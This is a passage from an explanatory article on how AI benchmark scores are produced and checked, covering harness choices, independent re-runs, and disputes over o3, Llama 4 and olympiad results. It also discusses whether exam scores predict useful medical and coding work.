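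ARC Prize argues that a common harness makes models from different developers comparable. The foundation also believes that a machine with truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions. It originally wanted to keep human ingenuity out of the result, with good reason. In an experiment described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

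OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain no knowledge of the games. The company says that a test without them underestimates what its customers get, because it trains its models with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepts it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He concedes that using different settings for different developers may make the comparison unequal, but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

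The adapter is arguably also the fairer harness for comparing Astra with people, because people remember why they made their last move. The same argument wouldn't justify letting Astra write and run its own programs, which it could do in another harness ARC Prize tried. ARC Prize pointed out that the human testers had no such help.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models. If each model ran with its own developer's settings, the scores would reflect the quality of those settings as well as the models. Identical treatment can still favour one model, though, because a model that relies on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning.

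The worst comparison mixes the two harnesses, and many reports made it. They set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that Sol had scored on the non-public games, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits that the outlet had made this mistake itself, puts the proper comparison at 62.7% to 7.8%, still a very large gain.

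TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. That doesn't guarantee a score near 100%, because extra actions lower the score. Nvidia may also have designed its harness for these games. But with enough help from software, a model that scored less than half as much as Astra on the Standard harness could also finish the test.

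## How independent checks are made and how far they differ from developers' figures

A developer that announces a score has usually picked the test, chosen the settings and done the marking itself. Its *self-reported score* may be accurate, but readers have to trust the company. In an *independent re-run*, another body gives the same model the same test to see whether it gets the same score. Because the questions are the same, a re-run can't reveal whether the model had seen them in training. To check that, the tester needs a *held-out test*, whose questions neither the public nor the developers have. Written exams also allow *official marking*, in which the people who run the exam mark the model's answers as they would a candidate's.

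### How testers run a check

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its procedure is a good example of a careful check.

The tester first needs access to the model that customers use. DeepSeek lets anyone download V4 Pro, so CAISI (2026) ran it on its own cloud servers and avoided the faults that outside providers can introduce. Testers can reach a closed model such as GPT-5 only through an online service, and have to trust that the company is serving the model it announced. Epoch AI tests only models that it can run itself, so it can't check a model that a company hasn't released.

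The tester then fixes the tests and settings before seeing any results. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, including those for temperature, reply length and reasoning. In the tests of agents, it gave every model the same software and set a limit on the amount of text. Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature and gives no general instructions beyond the test prompt. Recommended settings show more of what a model can do, while a uniform set-up is easier to defend as equal treatment. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

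Before relying on its own numbers, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. This makes a broken installation unlikely, but it wouldn't reveal a fault in the agent software, which GPQA Diamond doesn't use. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and limits on text.

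The tester runs the remaining tests only after that, then publishes the results with their uncertainty. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes the task code and the full record of each run. It puts the records behind a CAPTCHA to keep bots from copying the questions into training data. Such records can explain otherwise puzzling results. An early Mistral model scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because it often failed to give its answer in the required form.

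### How large the differences are

Epoch AI has compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published scores of eight developers' models from 2024 and 2025. For each developer, it used the best model it had tested.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
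| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI tested each gap by dividing it by the standard error of Epoch AI's own score. For GPT-5, that gives (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 = 0.55, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

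However, the test would have missed moderate exaggeration, because with these standard errors a gap must exceed about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Both sides also used the same questions, so only the smaller variation between runs should matter, and the calculation makes real gaps seem more likely to be due to chance than they are.

The gaps are at most 2.8 points, and their small size is more reassuring than the significance test. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed. For the other seven models, the developers' scores were 1.1 points higher on average, and higher in six of the seven cases. That may be a slight bias or chance, and it would hardly change anyone's view of a model.

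Some gaps have been much larger. Anthropic claimed 65% on the same test for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the difference to settings but couldn't identify which ones, because people who publish scores often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research fellowship program SPAR, covers many more tests and finds a larger average difference. SPAR fellow Sam Donahue collected 194 cases in which a developer and an outside tester had scored the same model on the same benchmark. Developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6).

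Most of the matching relied on language models. One model grouped the different names that three databases use for the same developer, AI model or benchmark, repeating the comparison three times in doubtful cases. It also helped judge whether the developer and the outside evaluator had used the same method. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists 27 problems that an audit of the project found, including a bias towards reasoning models when choosing which version of a model to compare. If the developer tested a model at high reasoning effort and the outside evaluator tested it at medium effort, a gap appears even though both scores are correct. The confidence interval doesn't account for such mismatches.

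The project's pages are also inconsistent about the average bias. The methods page has an example in which the two scores differ by 0.2 points, which is described as typical of the average bias. But the average bias is given as 5.0, with its interval, on the results page and again in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026), so the example is probably wrong.

Even if the average gap is 5 points, developers may not be overstating their scores by that much, because honest differences in method would also contribute to the gap. Wrong settings tend to lower a score, and developers know which prompt and settings suit their model, so an outsider who uses the same set-up for every model will often get a slightly lower score. Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, so these figures are no reason to trust one country's self-reported scores less than the other's.

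### Inflated scores and selected tests

A developer can publish only correct scores and still give too favorable a picture of its model. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI, which had confirmed one of DeepSeek's scores, judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI measured all the percentages below.

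| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (programming) | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 63 | 46 |

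DeepSeek's model is ahead by about 2 points on a simple average of the five science and mathematics tests, but behind by 13 on the other four. Someone who saw only the science and mathematics scores would consider the models equal, even though none of those scores is inflated. A re-run can't correct that impression, because it uses the same tests the developer chose. The tester has to choose its own tests, as CAISI did.

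DeepSeek's report does not include PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond or the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. This doesn't prove cherry-picking, because DeepSeek could not simply have run two of them itself. CAISI built PortBench and has not released it, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the semi-private puzzles from the public. V4 Pro may have uneven abilities, or its developers may have concentrated on the kinds of tasks found in well-known tests. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct. The gap is 5 points on the public programming test and 16 on PortBench, the private one, which hints at the second explanation. But PortBench also has a different task, in which the model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language.

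The PortBench gap is quite uncertain. CAISI reports a standard error of 5.4 points for V4 Pro's score. If the standard error for Opus 4.6 is about 4 points, as it is for the later Opus 4.8, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 29 points. The security score is less direct than the others because CAISI ran only some of the tasks on V4 Pro and estimated the full result from them.

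Part of the lag could also come from the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Both programming tests and the security test use agents, and reproducing the GPQA score did not test how well that software suited V4 Pro.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. This time CAISI reproduced two of the developer's scores, on GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics contest. It ran a compressed version of the model, which stores the parameters less precisely and is apparently the version Z.ai serves to customers, so it also checked whether compression had damaged the model.

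Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed with the first claim, but its results contradict the second. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and was 12 points behind on the public SWE-bench Verified. Both models scored 91% on GPQA Diamond. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when Z.ai released its model.

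CAISI's comparison was independent of the developers, but it was not equal in every respect. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, so that they would refuse fewer tasks. Those scores show what the models can do, but the public can't use those versions.

### Tests that outsiders can't inspect

PortBench is secret, which keeps it out of training data but also prevents critics from checking whether its hidden tests reject working programs, as tests in SWE-bench Verified were found to do. OpenAI found those faults only because its auditors could read the tasks. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench, but a description wouldn't reveal a badly written test.

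CAISI also has an interest in the results. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and NIST promised "continued U.S. leadership in AI" in its press release on an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models. A finding that Chinese models trail American ones suits that aim. The earlier evaluation also used private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

The finding about V4 Pro also draws on tests other than PortBench, however. PortBench should count for only about a tenth of the model's result, because CAISI weights five subject areas equally and PortBench is one of two programming tests that V4 Pro took. Among the other tests, a nonprofit runs ARC-AGI-2, and the security test is public. On an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. That average covers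 several years and many models, so it doesn't confirm the eight-month lag for V4 Pro, but it makes a lag of that size unsurprising.

Donahue found that the gap between the two countries' best models ranges from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the index. He suggests that his own index has the smallest gap because it leaves out self-reported scores. That can't explain the whole difference, because Artificial Analysis, whose index has the largest gap, also does its own testing. The percentages are on different scales, so the nearly fivefold range probably exaggerates the disagreement.

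CAISI could answer much of the objection by letting a second institute run PortBench, or by publishing old tasks after replacing them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to explore another possible drawback of secrecy. They simulated six AI companies that spend money to improve their models and watch their benchmark scores, along with customers who care about a different mix of abilities than the benchmarks reward. When the evaluator withheld the questions and their weighting, scores matched customer satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weighting favored. Much of this follows from the simulation's assumptions, and Dave and colleagues offer it only as a source of hypotheses. But it makes sense that keeping questions secret can't help much if the test rewards the wrong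 abilities.

### OpenAI's o3 and a test that OpenAI owned

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its model o3 and said that it had solved over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI then measured its score at about 10%.

Chance can't account for the 15-point gap. OpenAI's result came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290, so the standard errors are about 3 and 2 points, and the gap is about four times the standard error of the difference. But the two tests used different problems, and OpenAI had let o3 use a lot of computing time, possibly with a better harness. The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 in December, said OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products.

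The 25% may therefore have been correct for the model and test conditions OpenAI used in December. OpenAI's chart also included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's later result, though the announcement led with the higher one. But nobody outside the company could repeat the test, and people who used o3 in April got weaker performance than the headline had led them to expect.

OpenAI had also paid for the problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions, which made matters worse. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only on the day o3 was announced, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and it began preparing 50 more whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

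FrontierMath was a held-out test for every developer except OpenAI, because the others could not see the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them, and the lower score in April doesn't suggest it, because OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in Epoch AI's run. Outsiders can't judge from the records either, since Epoch AI publishes the models' work on only 10 problems. The trade-off is the same as with PortBench, except that one competitor had privileged access to FrontierMath.

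A company's money can influence a tester even if the company can't see the questions. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may have a conflict of interest if the companies they assess pay them or buy services from them. Epoch AI now lists its dedicated grants and commissioned work on a public page, which doesn't remove the conflict but lets readers take it into account. Test ownership is also seldom clear-cut. The tests CAISI used on DeepSeek included FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, both of which OpenAI developed.

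### Llama 4 on the chat leaderboard

The developer had measured the higher o3 score itself. The Llama 4 results were misleading even though an independent site, LMArena, collected them. Visitors to LMArena see two anonymous replies to the same message and vote for the one they prefer. The site then calculates ratings from the votes, much as chess federations do from games.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put it in second place. The rating was for an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but most readers would have assumed the rating described the model they could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also changed its rules and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked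 around 32nd.

The votes were counted correctly, and people did prefer the experimental version's replies. But the comparison failed the first step of a check, which is to get hold of the released model. On GPQA Diamond, Meta's published score was only 2.8 points higher than the one Epoch AI measured for the released Maverick. Meta's announcement was therefore roughly right about one test and badly misleading about another, so readers can't rely on a general opinion of a developer's honesty to decide which of its numbers to trust.

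### Olympiad medals and who marked them

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write full proofs for six problems worth 7 points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its own unreleased model had solved five of the six, scoring 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for a gold medal.

OpenAI had three former medalists mark its model's proofs and counted a score only when they agreed. Google DeepMind submitted its model's proofs to the Olympiad's own coordinators, who marked them by the same criteria as the students' work. Google DeepMind's score is therefore better established. The official guidelines determine how many points to deduct for a gap in a nearly complete proof. Outside markers without those guidelines could easily differ by a point, and one point less would have meant silver. But OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician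 could look for mistakes, which is not possible with most self-reported scores.

The Olympiad's coordinators marked only the finished proofs, so they could not know how many drafts a model had written or how it had chosen among them. The Olympiad's president said that the organizers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether people had helped, or say whether the results could be reproduced.

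The MathArena team gave the same problems to models that were already publicly available. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 31% of the points, too few for a bronze medal. Publicly available models were therefore well short of the performance reported in that month's headlines. The result doesn't contradict the two companies, because other models earned their medals.

By the July 2026 contest, outsiders could get much stronger results with released models. A former Google engineer who did not work for the models' developers got perfect scores from three of them. A computer checked the proofs, which removes almost all dispute about marking, though someone still has to check that the version written for the computer states the original problem correctly. Two Chinese companies also claimed full marks for their own models, but how credible those claims are depends on who marked the proofs and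 whether outsiders can run the models.

### How much goes unchecked

The well-known disputes concern models that many people wanted to test, but *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) also covers ordinary results. It combines about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models from leaderboards, papers and company reports into one database. For GPT-5 alone, the database contains 213 results on 118 benchmarks from 19 organizations. Of these results, 202 (95%) were published without the temperature, the limit on reply length or both, so nobody could be sure of repeating the run from the published information.

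The share for all models is 96.5%, so GPT-5 is not an exception. When a developer and an outside party both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the outside party gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developer gave none. These figures describe only what is in the database, and testers may have recorded settings that a leaderboard then left out. But readers can't use unpublished settings to compare two scores.

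For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. That party was often an outside leaderboard, so the figure does not mean that developers' claims almost never get checked. Scores that only the developer has reported are most common in tests of agents, at about 15%, which is unfortunate because the harness matters most there.

In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold doesn't account for chance variation, and the comparison can't show which score was right. Still, a second measurement evidently often gives a different number, so a score from only one source should be treated as provisional.

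Reuel and colleagues propose a standard record for each score that gives the exact test, the measure, the settings and who ran it. Their example is a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH". The record shows that this is accuracy on a smaller set called MATH-500, and that it comes from Artificial Analysis. Such a record would have put the name of the tested model next to the rating, though it wouldn't have stopped Meta from advertising its experimental version.

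Developers' reports seldom include outside tests. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) sampled 40 technical reports on open models from 2020 to 2026 and found a third-party evaluation in eight of them. Eight reports reran the rival models under the same conditions, and 22 copied at least some of the rivals' scores from elsewhere, which risks the kind of mixed comparison that many reporters made with GPT-6 Astra. Language models coded the reports for this review, and no person has checked their coding. The definition of third-party evaluation also seems generous, since the Mistral 7B report qualified by mentioning that "independent human evaluation was conducted". But the count leaves out tests that outsiders ran after a report appeared. Anyone can download these models, so eight in 40 understates how many eventually get an outside test.

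For closed models, outsiders depend much more on the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When companies do grant deeper access, they can influence what the assessors test, when they test it and what they publish. Negative findings might then go unpublished, which would make the published checks look better than the full set. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and disclose their financial ties, and want to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Their proposal covers safety and security, but the same rules would make checks of exam scores more credible.

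The law requires little independent checking, and none of the rules described here requires a company to have a bar exam or Olympiad score checked before announcing it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardized protocols, as Dave and colleagues note. The duty falls on the developers themselves, and its purpose is to find dangers. In the United States, a federal requirement that developers report to the government ended in 2025. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks and to state how far outside evaluators were involved.

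## Whether exam scores predict useful work

An outside tester can confirm a model's score and rule out leaked questions and bad marking without learning whether the model would be useful in a clinic or an office. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A medical licensing exam may measure textbook knowledge well but the ability to care for patients poorly, so any claim about its construct validity has to specify the ability.

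### What a pass implies about a person

When a medical student passes a written exam, a hospital draws conclusions about skills that no question touched. A multiple-choice paper can't show whether the candidate gets a clear account of the symptoms from a frightened patient, or notices that the patient has forgotten to mention a drug. The hospital's reasoning has several premises:

1. The candidate earned the marks by knowing the material and applying it.
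2. The questions are a fair sample of the material.
3. People who know this material have usually acquired certain untested skills too, because they learned both during the same years of lectures and supervised practice.
4. This candidate learned the material in roughly the way those people did.
5. The job requires those skills under conditions similar to those in which people learned them.

The conclusion is that the candidate can probably do the job, at least as a beginner. With a good, fresh exam, the first two premises may hold for a model as well. The third is a fact about people, and the fourth is false for a language model, which learned mostly from text and never examined a patient under supervision. Without that premise, the model's exam score is no longer a reason to think it has the untested skills, though it may have learned a good deal about questioning patients from written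 case histories. Davis's complaint about physics exams and watermelons has the same structure.

Everyday language makes this gap easy to overlook. As Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out, people understand a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a colleague, and they assume that related abilities come with it. He compares three accounts of what would justify using the word:

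- On Borsboom's causal account, the ability must really exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores.
- On the account of Messick and Kane, what matters is whether the evidence supports the particular conclusion that someone draws from a score.
- Cronbach and Meehl defined an ability in 1955 by its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations to other abilities and to observable tasks. Reasoning, for example, should show up in syllogisms, number sequences and planning problems, and should go along with a good working memory.

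Freiesleben prefers the third account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and because researchers can check a network of relations fairly easily by giving the same model as many tests as they like. He would start from the network that psychologists have established for people, but he concedes that the network for models may differ. This matters for exams because the third premise has no counterpart for models if abilities that go together in people do not go together in models.

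Exam scores may still predict how well a model does a job. Researchers can test this in models directly, without relying on the comparison with people. They would record the exam scores of a range of models, have each one do the job, and see whether the higher scorers do it better. If so, the exam is a useful predictor, even if it works for a quite different reason than it does in people.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the general requirement as

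M(F) ∧ A → I.

Any conclusion drawn from models' exam scores depends on assumptions as well as the scores. The narrowest conclusion is that a model would do about as well on more questions of the same kind. This follows if the exam questions played no part in building the model, were drawn independently from one population, and are numerous enough. Broader conclusions need more assumptions, each supported by its own evidence, and must be narrowed where that evidence is missing. For example, concluding from a medical exam that a model gives patients good advice requires assuming, among other things, that patients will give it the information an exam question would have supplied.

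Measuring the link also requires an exam on which models get different scores. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports results for four leading models of 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Their scores ranged from 95.6% to 97.2%, with no significant difference between any two. Scores this close can't predict which model would best assist a doctor.

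### How often benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark makers justify the claims they attach to scores. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. A language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read the remainder and coded the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

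Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, which leaves about 207 benchmarks with none. The bar was low, since a benchmark's makers only had to argue that their design came closer to what users want. Only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third (32.4%) compared models with a human baseline, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the comparison most relevant to useful work.

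Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and even writing a correct database query from a plain-language request counted as one. Exam-style questions fell into a separate category of "representative" tasks, which 36.9% of the benchmarks used.

Exam questions can also be unrepresentative in ways that don't matter for people. The AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with large, awkward numbers, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues say language models struggle with.

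The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Second reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement with the first reviewers averaged only 0.52 on a statistic related to Cohen's kappa. The review also stops at 2024 and covers conference papers, so it provides little evidence about the tests that companies and institutes have built since. But many of the benchmarks it covers are still in use, so any missing validity checks still matter.

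### Medical knowledge without the familiar answer

Researchers have studied the link between exam scores and useful work most thoroughly in medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the first premise, that a model earns its marks by applying what it knows. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 questions. Six models answered both versions of these 68, with a prompt to reason step by step.

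Every model did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a drop suggests the models had been matching patterns.

The two versions are not quite equivalent, because a candidate can pick the best option in the original without being sure that the others are wrong, but has to reject all the others in the altered version. When a question asks for the most likely diagnosis, the second-best option can look acceptable once the best one is gone. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how many marks people would have lost. The published confidence intervals are also odd, because all their limits are multiples of 1/74. They probably come from a version of the test with 74 questions.

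Even so, a fall from 81% to 43% seems too large to come from harder questions alone. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest losses. That kind of training is now standard, so the leading models of 2026 might lose less. The study supports only the narrow conclusion that some models with good MedQA scores in early 2025 depended heavily on seeing a familiar answer.

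### When patients have to use the model

A model may know the right answer and still fail to get it across to the person who needs it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomized study with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. (Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford is the first author of both this study and the benchmark review.)

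Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, out of five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a reader should consider. The participants imagined that they had the symptoms at home. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The study collected 600 responses per group.

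The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

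The control group was better at naming a relevant condition than the participants with a model, with 1.76 times the odds. If a third of the participants with a model named one, nearly half of the control group would have. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Participants with a model chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, while the models alone averaged 56.3%, so on this task the models' own advice was often wrong too.

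The first loss in the table occurred because the models often lacked necessary information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left some out, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. The models' advice was also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

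Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether exam questions could have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on a topic with its users' success on the same topic. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Across topics, the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

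The difference in level is convincing, but the missing correlation is weaker evidence. Some topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had only six, so a model with 80% accuracy would have a standard error of about 16 points on that topic, which is enough noise to hide a real relationship. The analysis also tested whether exam scores predict which *topics* will go well. Researchers would need many more than three models to test whether a *model* with a higher exam score helps its users more.

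Simulated patients, a cheaper substitute for human participants, didn't predict the results well either. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient and ran each scenario ten times with each model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their choices were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right course of action or none did. Their scores for naming relevant conditions had no relationship with people's scores.

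The participants used the models between August and October 2024, so the study describes models that are now out of date. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, but their exam scores are not enough to show that, because the 2024 models failed to help their users even though they could give most of the correct answers.

Letting the model lead the conversation might help. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomized trial at two centres in China in which a chatbot called PreA questioned patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report for the doctor. Among the 2,069 patients analysed, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes if the patient had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it. Patients who used PreA also found communication easier, rating it 3.99 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.44 without it. However, they first spent about three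 and a half minutes with the chatbot, so it saved time only for the doctors. The specialists found PreA's reports more helpful than the control group's, but this is a weak comparison because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

### Models compared with clinicians

Recent models do much better at some clinical tasks than at others. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standardized cases. The models were consistently weakest at *differential diagnosis*, in which a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms before the test results are in. They were better at naming the final diagnosis, which is mostly what an exam question tests when it supplies all the findings and asks for the diagnosis.

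*MentalHospital (2026)* tested 12 models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees outscored the best specialized medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts outscored it by 37. The experts were also rated higher than the best model for interviewing (4.25 compared with 3.72), but lower for expressed empathy (1.22 compared with 2.16). The best models also got higher ratings for the appropriateness of their treatment, so ratings of manner and treatment alone would not have shown the large gap in the objective measures.

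Google's AMIE system did much better in medicine. According to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, it held simulated consultations over several visits per patient and wrote management plans that were no worse than those of board-certified primary care physicians. At the first visit its plans were more appropriate overall, and the physicians did not do better in any area. These results count against any general claim that models can pass medical exams but can't hold a consultation. But Google designed AMIE for medical conversation, so the results don't show that every model with a similar exam score could do the same.

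### A trial with real patients in Kenya

The strongest evidence about actual care comes from a trial in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 clinical officers who worked either with or without a language model in their electronic records system. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The model read their notes during the consultation and displayed advice, which the officers could ignore. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

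Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the model group but under 9% of the control group, so a high failure rate at such a clinic would make the model look worse than it was. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, and the estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

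Other results were more favourable. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the model. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The experts relied on the clinical officers' notes, and the model commented on those notes as the officers wrote them, so part of the gain may be better record-keeping. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not change detectably. The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the model, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

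Clinical officers in the trial often did not fully follow the model's advice, even when it was sound. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged that the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A model with a higher exam score would not have helped much where the officers disregarded sound advice.

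Agweyu and colleagues did not compare models with different exam scores, so their trial can't show whether a better score leads to better care. That would be hard to establish, because failures in the trial were so rare that a study of modest effects on serious outcomes such as hospital admission would need over 100,000 patients. Researchers would also have to run a similar study for each model they compared.

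### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

SWE-bench Verified looks closer to real work than medical exams do, because its tasks come from actual software projects. But a project's *maintainers*, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, may still reject code that passes the hidden tests if it is hard to read, doesn't fit the rest of the project or causes problems elsewhere.

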